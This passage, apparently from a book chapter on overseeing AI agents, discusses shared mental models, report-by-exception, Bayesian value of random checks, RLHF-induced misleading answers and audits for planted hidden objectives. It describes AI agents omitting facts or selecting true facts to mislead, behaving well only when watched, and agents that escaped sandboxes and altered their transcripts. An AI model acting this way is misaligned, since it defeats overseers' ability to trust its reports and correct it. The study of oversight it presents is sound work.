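Hoeft, Jentsch and Smith-Jentsch (2005), in *Exploring The Role Of Shared Mental Models For Implicit Coordination In Teams*, asked whether people must know they share a model before they can use it. Hoeft (2006), in *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams*, then tested this with 60 pairs of students. Each pair planned routes for an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle. Partners shared a map on their screens and could communicate only by typing. Each had some facts the other lacked.

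In some pairs, both partners had the same training. In others, the partners' training taught opposing strategies, such as whether to first consider using both vehicles or only one. Hoeft also told each pair that their training was the same or that it was different, which was untrue for half of the pairs. The experiment could therefore separate the effect of sharing a mental model from the effect of believing it was shared.

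People didn't volunteer more information when they believed they had the same training as their partner, and actually having the same training didn't make them more likely to act on the information they received. Hoeft measured the quality of each person's mental model by comparing their answers with the strategies in their own training, so partners with different training could both do well. People with better models volunteered more information, and pairs with better models discussed more of the facts that mattered, with an average score of 30.1 compared with 22.2 for the others.

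Hoeft's experiment has several limitations. Hoeft measured the quality of people's mental models but didn't assign it, so more able or more motivated students may have both learned more and typed more. Most participants believed they shared a model regardless of what Hoeft told them, which made any effect of that belief harder to detect. The experiment didn't measure how good the finished routes were. A pair's score also rose with every important fact they discussed, so a pair that skipped a message because their shared knowledge made it unnecessary would have scored lower.

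The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether shared knowledge can replace messages. It does suggest that someone who understands the task well is better at choosing what to pass on, which fits TACT's finding that the leaders of the best naval teams volunteered more information.

Pairs with a false belief about their training discussed more of the important facts than pairs with a true belief, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05). Hoeft suggests that the pairs with a false belief noticed a mismatch and talked more to resolve it. An AI agent may not do its share of noticing and resolving a mismatch. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models did less than people to establish common ground and seemed to proceed as if it already existed.

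### Learning when an AI system errs

The most valuable part of an overseer's mental model is knowing when the agent is likely to be wrong. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn this. Participants saw objects from an imaginary production line and decided whether to accept an AI system's verdict on each. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and taking over the job earned nothing. The system was right 80% of the time, so accepting every verdict would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and participants could make money only by working out when not to trust the system.

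Participants had no explanations to read, but they could see each object's features and learned after each round whether the verdict was right. They did better when a simple rule described the system's errors, such as failing only on blue squares, than when they had to learn several conditions. They did worse when the system failed on only some of the objects that fitted the rule, and when the objects had more features to track.

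So people can learn to oversee a system without reports if its errors are simple and regular and the people get prompt feedback. A coding agent's jobs have far more features than a coloured shape, and its errors may not follow any rule a person could state. An overseer can probably learn that her agent is unreliable with dates, but she is much less likely to learn that it fails when two particular libraries are used with an old file format.

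It may also help overseers to see information about the situation before they see the AI system's advice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. In half of the study, the AI system gave wrong advice 40% of the time, always under a condition that participants had to discover for themselves. Those who first saw information on satellites, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry became better at recognising when the advice was wrong.

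That result doesn't show that the order helped, because the comparison group never saw this information. Still, it supports giving an overseer some facts about the job itself. The engineer can't learn that her agent mishandles unusual dates if its reports never mention which jobs contained them.

### Working with an artificial teammate

A shared mental model requires the overseer to have a model of the agent and the agent to have some representation of what she knows and wants. Without that representation, the agent can't identify which messages she doesn't need.

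Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke and colleagues studied this with a simulated three-person drone crew. The pilot needed route information from a navigator and had to agree speed and altitude with a photographer, all by text message. Of the thirty crews, ten had a computer program as the pilot, ten had a novice, and ten had an experimenter who had practised giving and requesting information at the right moments.

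Crews with the program scored about the same overall as crews with a novice pilot, but photographed targets less efficiently. Crews with the experimenter did best. Crews with the program also exchanged less information, both requested and volunteered, than all-human crews. Crews whose members volunteered more information tended to perform better and had a better grasp of the situation. The program could handle only a narrow range of language, so a current agent would probably do better. However, fluent writing doesn't ensure that an agent can identify what its teammates need.

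*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment in which 68 people made burgers with an AI agent in a simulated kitchen. Each person worked with one version of the agent that had an explicit way to infer their intentions from their actions and messages, and with another version that didn't. The ability to infer what someone else believes and intends is called theory of mind.

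People felt that they understood the first version better and that it understood them, but teams didn't perform significantly better with it. So if an employer asked overseers whether they and their agents understood each other, the answers could be encouraging even if the work hadn't improved.

The experiment also varied who could send messages. Teams did worse when both the person and the agent could send them, and most participants thought messages added to their burden. Zhang and colleagues conclude that watching a partner's actions can work as well as talking. This may be true in a kitchen where both cooks are in plain view and have only seconds to act. But an agent moving billing records does most of its work out of its overseer's sight, so she can't learn much from its behaviour without a report of it.

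### Explaining only the differences

If an agent had a good model of what its overseer believes, it could leave out everything she already knows. Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues formalized this idea in 2017 as model reconciliation. When the agent's plan is the best one according to its own model of the world but looks wrong according to the overseer's, the agent tells her only about the differences between the two models that make the plan look wrong.

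An explanation, in this sense, is a set of corrections to the overseer's model. It is complete if, once she has made the corrections, no other plan looks better to her than the agent's:

Cost of the agent's plan in her corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in her corrected model

A minimal explanation is a complete one with the fewest possible corrections.

Suppose a delivery robot sets off on the long loop around a building, and its overseer wonders why. There are four routes.

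| Route | What the overseer believes | What the robot has recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 2 minutes | Blocked |
| Goods lift | 3 minutes | Out of service |
| Loop around the building | 5 minutes | 7 minutes, because of a wet floor |
| Courtyard | 6 minutes | Gate locked |

If the robot reports only that the corridor is blocked, the loop still looks wrong to her because she thinks the lift would take three minutes. If it reports only that the lift is out of service, the corridor still looks better. If it reports both, the loop looks like the fastest remaining route, at five minutes compared with six through the courtyard. These two facts are the minimal explanation, so the robot can leave out the wet floor, the locked gate and anything else that doesn't affect the choice.

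This explanation could stop working if she learned about the wet floor, because the loop would then take seven minutes in her model and the courtyard would look better. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of explanation, which no further correction can undermine. Here it must include the blocked corridor, the broken lift and the locked gate. She then knows that the loop is the only way through, however long it takes.

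The minimal explanation also leaves her expecting the delivery two minutes too early. This may not matter for a parcel, but it could for something urgent. The explanation shows her why the robot chose its route but doesn't give her an accurate picture of the building. An overseer who has to decide whether the delivery should go ahead may need the fact the robot left out.

The method has a more serious limit for oversight. It produces an explanation only when a plan looks wrong to the overseer, so a plan that looks right because she is mistaken needs no explanation at all. In the billing example, the request to delete the old database looked reasonable because the engineer thought she had a good backup. An agent that followed this method strictly could have the skipped records in its log and still not report them. (The same search could also find a false statement that makes a plan look right.)

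The agent must also know what its overseer believes. If the robot's records wrongly show that she knows about the lift, it will mention only the corridor. She may reveal the mistake by questioning the route, but only if she notices the route. The robot also has lists of routes and times to compare. A coding agent usually has no list of what its overseer believes about a database, so it would have to guess from her instructions and earlier messages.

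The agent could avoid explaining itself by choosing the plan its overseer expects, which the same research group calls explicable planning. The robot can't do this if the corridor is blocked. If the corridor is only crowded and would take 12 minutes, the robot could go that way without surprising anyone, but it would arrive five minutes later than by the loop.

Whether to do this depends on how much the overseer's time is worth relative to the robot's. If she needs 30 seconds to read a one-line explanation and get back to work, the robot should explain and take the loop unless a minute of her time is worth more than ten minutes of the robot's. Some versions of the method make this tradeoff automatically by weighing the length of the explanation against how much less efficient the expected plan is.

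When the robot does what she expects, the delivery is slower and she doesn't learn that the corridor is crowded. She will go on expecting the wrong route, and the robot will lose five minutes each time. Similarly, a coding agent that always used the method its overseer would have chosen might be easy to follow, but she would miss out on any better method.

### What an overseer needs before she can skip a report

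A mental model can replace a report only where the overseer could have predicted the report's contents. That requires the agent to behave consistently, the job to resemble earlier ones, and the overseer to find out when her predictions were wrong.

Consistency is partly a matter of degree. If an agent tests its backups on 95% of jobs, an engineer who assumes it always does so will be wrong about one job in 20. That error rate may be acceptable for a job she can easily undo, but not for a permanent deletion.

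An overseer can struggle to tell whether a job resembles earlier ones, because the important difference may lie in material that only the agent has processed. An engineer who had approved ten similar moves of customer records without trouble would have good reason to expect an eleventh to go well, and no way to know that some of the billing records use an older date format. If she knows that the agent mishandles dates, her mental model could still help her decide where to look, but she couldn't use it to determine whether the agent mishandled them this time.

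Feedback can take a long time to accumulate. Suppose an agent makes a particular kind of error in 2% of its outputs, and an overseer needs five examples to recognise the pattern. If she finds out about every error, this takes about 250 outputs, or 25 hours at ten decisions an hour. If she finds out about only one in four, it takes 1,000 outputs, or 100 hours. People in Bansal's experiment learned quickly because they found out immediately whether each verdict was right, whereas an engineer may not discover a missing record until a customer complains.

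Even a shared mental model that starts out accurate has to be kept up to date. Lindley and colleagues describe three teams, including their own, in which people's understanding diverged as they worked. Members of a machine-learning team thought they were pursuing the same objective but understood it slightly differently, and often didn't notice until the next meeting. Lindley's team kept its goals in files that agents could read but often didn't update them when people's intentions changed, so an agent could follow a file exactly and still do something nobody wanted any more.

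More written context doesn't necessarily solve this. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that files of background information made agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success. They suggest that people and agents rebuild their shared understanding at "consequential moments", when acting on an outdated assumption would be hard to undo. In a team of scientists they studied, an agent did something similar by asking about the team's plans one question at a time, and three people gave three different answers to one of the questions. These small case studies didn't test whether the practice prevents errors, but they fit the earlier argument for giving an overseer more evidence before an irreversible step.

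A new version of an agent can suddenly make its overseer's accurate mental model wrong. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs, 300 of which involve dates. The old version makes mistakes only with dates, so its overseer checks all 300 and accepts the rest. The new version makes half as many mistakes, but some of them are in currency conversions, which she has learned to accept without checking.

| | Old version | New version |
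|---|---|---|
| Date jobs done wrong (of 300) | 200 | 40 |
| Other jobs done wrong (of 700) | 0 | 60 |
| All jobs done right (of 1,000) | 800 | 900 |
| Errors she catches by checking date jobs | 200 | 40 |
| Errors she misses | 0 | 60 |

The agent has improved from 80% to 90% correct, but 60 errors now get past her instead of none, even if her checks never fail. In a second paper from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found the same effect with real people. When an update made an AI system more accurate but introduced errors that people hadn't learned to expect, the person and the system together did worse than before.

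Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure called compatibility for how well an update fits what people have already learned. It is the share of the old version's correct outputs that the new version also gets right. In the example, if the new version still gets all the previously correct date jobs right, its compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5%. The other 7.5%, though small, contains every error she misses. Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers can train a new version to avoid such errors, though this usually lowers its overall accuracy somewhat.

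A company that can't retrain the agent can still run the old and new versions on past jobs whose correct results it knows. It could then tell overseers only about the kinds of job that the new version gets wrong more often. A line such as "currency conversions now fail more often" would take seconds to read. But the company can find new errors only in the kinds of job it has saved, so it would still make sense for overseers to return to fuller reports and wider checks for a while after each update.

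## When the absence of a report hides misalignment

An overseer who knows her agent well may tell it to report only what she wouldn't expect. This saves her a lot of reading, but she then has to take silence as a sign that all is well. It is one only if the agent would have noticed a problem, judged it worth reporting and wanted her to know. (An AI system can fail to "want" this without having feelings. Training may have left it more likely to omit facts that would cost it her approval.)

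If any of these conditions fails, the overseer hears nothing, just as she would if the job had gone well. She also needs to know which one failed, because an agent that never noticed a problem can't report it, however candid it is.

### Failing to notice

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports. The ship's anti-air warfare officer had told his captain that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as if to attack. According to Sperry, he hadn't confirmed these reports, and a glance at the display in front of him would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

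Mixed-up identification numbers contributed to the mistake. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the ship's computer switched Flight 655 to a number used by a nearby ship, USS Sides, and gave the old number to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, the crew answered that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

The crew reported that the aircraft was descending and didn't report that it was actually climbing. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft hadn't come to join the fight. The captain had no reassuring report, although the evidence for one was on a screen in the same room.

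The mistake also spread beyond the ship. In his first public account, Crowe said the plane was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet. The official inquiry, Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

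The crew were under great stress and already expected an attack. Expectations can mislead people in calmer conditions too, since officers in the SAINT experiment made more errors when they knew their leader's view. But an AI agent can miss a fact without any stress. In the billing example, the import program logged the 212 skipped records, but the agent may never have connected them with the request to delete the old database. If the engineer had asked whether anything had gone wrong, the agent could have honestly answered no. The fixed program suggested earlier to compare record counts would still have caught the loss.

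### Judging a problem to be routine

David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because his radar showed it climbing gradually and it wasn't emitting the signals typical of an F-14. But Naval History and Heritage Command reports that he assumed the Vincennes had better information than he did and didn't pass on his assessment.

His assumption was reasonable, because the Vincennes had the more advanced radar. But the captain of the Vincennes could not tell a colleague who agreed with him from one who disagreed but deferred. An agent could similarly stay silent about the skipped records if it assumed that the engineer had already seen them in the log.

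An agent may also have a different idea from the engineer of what counts as routine. The import lost 212 of the old billing database's 1,204,310 records, or about 0.02%. Suppose the agent has learned that most large imports lose a few badly formatted rows, and it reports only losses above 0.1%. It could then lose up to 1,204 records without mentioning them. If each of the 212 missing records takes ten minutes to trace and repair, the engineer faces about 35 hours of work that a one-line report could have prevented.

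This agent is misaligned in the sense that it follows a rule its overseer didn't intend, even though it isn't hiding anything. She could easily correct the rule if she knew about it, but she can't tell from the agent's silence where it has set its threshold.

She could find out more by reading a random sample of the events that the agent classed as routine. If she reads 60 and finds none that she would have wanted to hear about, she can be 95% confident that such events make up less than about 5% of the total. Finding none in 300 lowers the limit to about 1%. But if the agent classes 5,000 events a week as routine, there could still be about 50 a week that she would have wanted to hear about. Sampling therefore works well only for finding common disagreements about what is routine.

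The threshold may also drift. Suppose the engineer approves dozens of jobs without reacting to reports of skipped records, and the agent's developer then trains the next version on those approvals. That version may be less likely to mention skipped records. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop, in which training reinforces weak oversight.

### When silence is informative

An agent that would rather not disclose a problem is harder to deal with, but economists have worked out when silence reveals the problem anyway. Suppose a seller knows the quality of her product, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. She can prove the number or say nothing, but she can't lie. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

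If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect a quality of 50, so any seller with a better product would prove it. Buyers would then know that the silent sellers were all below 50 and expect an average of 25. Sellers above 25 would then gain by proving their quality, and so on, until only the worst had any reason to stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

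In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops early if the seller might not know the quality. A seller who knows nothing can't prove her ignorance, so one with bad news can stay silent and pass for her. Let q be the chance that the seller doesn't know. She will reveal only qualities above some threshold t. At the threshold she does equally well either way, so t must equal the average quality of all the products whose sellers stay silent. For qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100, this gives:

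t = 100 × √q / (1 + √q)

| Chance that the seller doesn't know | Qualities she can hide |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 1% | 0 to 9 |
| 4% | 0 to 17 |
| 25% | 0 to 33 |

Even a little doubt about whether the seller knows her product's quality therefore lets her hide a lot. If there is a 1% chance that she doesn't know, she can hide the worst 9% of products.

People are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people with bad news often withheld it, and that the people they withheld it from weren't sceptical enough about the silence.

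Under report by exception, the agent reports only problems, so an overseer takes its silence as good news. She is right to do so if the agent wants her to know about problems. If it would rather have her approval, she should take silence on an important question as a bad sign. But she can't be sure the agent knew the answer, because agents do miss things.

She can remove much of this doubt by asking for specific facts on every job, such as the short table of record counts and backup source described earlier. The agent could easily look these facts up, so a missing answer would be suspicious, and she could check a false one. An agent that hadn't noticed a problem would also have to look. But this method covers only the questions she thought to ask.

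### True statements that mislead

An agent can also mislead its overseer by what it chooses to report. Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati, who helped develop the model reconciliation method, later pointed out that an agent with a model of a person's beliefs could use it to manipulate that person. Even without bad intentions, the agent might mislead a teammate to help the team reach its goal.

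The delivery robot described earlier needed two facts to justify taking the loop around the building. If it could make false statements, one would be enough, such as "the loop takes one minute". A developer who rewarded short, convincing explanations without requiring them to be true could therefore end up with a robot that makes things up.

Requiring every statement to match the robot's own records would rule out that falsehood, but not a misleading selection of facts. In the billing example, the agent could write "the backup finished at 14:05 and passed its integrity test". Both statements could be true, yet the engineer would probably conclude that she could safely delete the old database. The stronger form of model reconciliation, which looks for explanations that no further fact can overturn, would rule out this message if the agent had a record of what the backup contained.

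An agent that models its overseer's beliefs can leave out what she already knows, but it could use the same model to leave out the one fact that would change her mind. The report would look short and relevant to her in either case. An auditor could test for this by showing overseers the omitted facts after they had approved a job and counting how many would change their decision.

### What silence and clean checks are worth

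Probability theory gives a way to work out how much an overseer should learn from silence. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that her agent is misaligned. This number is only an illustration. After a job with no report of a problem, Bayes' rule gives:

New probability = 0.02 × M / (0.02 × M + 0.98 × A)

If an agent has a 2% chance of being misaligned, and aligned and misaligned agents would both stay silent on 90% of jobs, the chance is still 2% after one silent job or a hundred. If a misaligned agent stayed silent only half as often as an aligned one, a single silent job would lower the chance to about 1%. If a misaligned agent always stayed silent and an aligned one did so 90% of the time, a silent job would raise it slightly, to 2.2%.

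She can learn more from checks. Suppose 5% of a misaligned agent's actions are bad, and a check catches a bad action half the time. Each check then has a 2.5% chance of exposing a misaligned agent, so the chance that such an agent passes 30 checks is 0.975³⁰, or about 47%. If an aligned agent always passes, 30 clean checks lower the probability of misalignment from 2% to about 0.95%.

At five minutes each, these checks take two and a half hours and only roughly halve her doubt. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 120 clean checks, or ten hours. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

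| Assumption changed | Probability of misalignment after 30 clean checks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95% |
| Checks catch 90% of bad actions | 0.51% |
| Checks catch 5% of bad actions | 1.86% |
| Only 0.5% of a misaligned agent's actions are bad | 1.86% |
| An aligned agent also gets 2% of actions wrong | 1.27% |
| A misaligned agent behaves well whenever someone might check | 2.00% |

The calculation also assumes that she chooses the actions at random, that the agent can't tell which ones she will check, and that each result is independent of the others. If all 30 checks came from one kind of job, she would mostly learn about that kind of job.

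An agent that behaves well whenever someone might check is the most troubling case, because no number of checks would expose it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive severe misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have the pervasive kind without its knowledge. But it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

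Random checks are also much better at catching repeated misbehaviour than a single bad act. If an overseer checks 10% of actions and catches half of the bad ones she checks, each bad action has a 5% chance of being exposed. She would have a 99.4% chance of catching an agent at least once if it did 100 bad things, but only a 5% chance of catching a single bad deletion. Random checks therefore can't replace a check before every irreversible step.

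All of this assumes that the record the overseer checks is accurate. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR found agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. An organisation that relies on checks should therefore store its records where the agent can't change them.

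Someone also has to look at the records in time. Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

### What training on approval can teach

An agent may learn to mislead its overseers even if nobody intends it to. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, this process can reward the model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

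Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave 10 engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge each program. The answers and programs came from models before and after RLHF.

| | Wrong answers that people accepted | Judgments that were mistaken |
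|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programs | Rose by 18.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. In the first setting, the share of wrong answers people caught fell from 59% to about 35%. The question-answering models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run.

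The time limits applied to the people who tested the models, not to the training. People without a time limit made the judgments behind the first reward model, and programs earned their reward automatically by passing the two simplest tests. Time pressure probably did make the readers easier to mislead, since their passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words) and an average reader gets through about 700 words in three minutes.

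Later work has cast serious doubt on how ordinary this training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passages that the questions were about. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which wasn't enough to determine the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could earn more reward mainly by sounding more convincing.

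They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the test with human judges or rerun the other two settings, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost some text.

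Wen and colleagues told their critics that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. This seems a weak description of how leading companies train their models, because a developer would normally try to give a reward model the information it needs. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the models it tested.

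It may also be more relevant to overseers than to the training of chatbots. An engineer who approves a migration after reading only the agent's summary is like a reward model that never receives the passage. Her approval depends on how the summary sounds. Training on thousands of approvals like hers rewards convincing summaries whether or not the migrations worked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Developers could reduce the problem by training only on approvals from overseers who had checked the underlying evidence.

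### Searching for behaviour that researchers have planted

Random checks examine an agent's actions one at a time. An auditor can also investigate the model itself, by questioning it at length or examining its internals. To test such audits, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether people can find it without being told what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings, did not. An ordinary overseer usually has no more access than the fourth team.

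Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this approach to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in four versions each, and then trained the models not to admit to them. The auditor, an AI agent, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

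The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used a second model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped with some models but were less effective overall, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and its benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against admitting the behaviour. It's hard to know which of these models an accidentally misaligned one would resemble.

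Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence, but the AI auditor failed to use it. The auditor ran the tools too rarely, couldn't pick out the useful results, or didn't work out what they meant. Human overseers have the same trouble with long logs, so replacing a human auditor with an AI doesn't ensure that the evidence gets used.

If an audit found hidden behaviour 58% of the time when it existed, and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower a 2% probability of misalignment to about 0.85%, roughly as much as the 30 clean checks did. But this auditor always made ten guesses, so its result would count as clean only after someone had tested and rejected all ten. This kind of audit suits a developer preparing to release a model better than an overseer with half an hour.

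### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. If a tool could translate these into words, an overseer might learn things that the model hadn't reported. The need for such tools is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes concern at Anthropic that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

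Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. They learn to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

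Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Auditing agents that used the method also investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and could succeed without access to that model's training data. This is encouraging because the team without such access failed in the 2025 experiment. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or understandable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to confirm their findings.

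Simpler tools look for one sign of trouble. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear signal inside the model that accompanies reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended work. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models, used this signal to build real-time detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that even individual neurons, the basic units of a model's network, can help an auditor find hidden behaviour.

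Wen and colleagues had less success with a similar detector. It scored 99.3% at recognising a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. But it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own misleading models. A detector that works on deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore miss misbehaviour that arises in other ways.

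One possible reason is that these models often had nothing inside them that marked their answers as false, because they never received the relevant part of the passage. If so, reading internal activity could reveal a fact that an agent detected and left out, but not one it never detected.

These tools also produce more text. A tool that wrote 20 words about each word in the 60,000-word billing log would produce 1.2 million words, which would take about 84 hours to read. In practice, another model would have to select what the overseer sees.

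In December 2026, Lindsey reported that translating internal activity into text was proving workable and that Anthropic was building monitors on such tools for everyday use. But the team didn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
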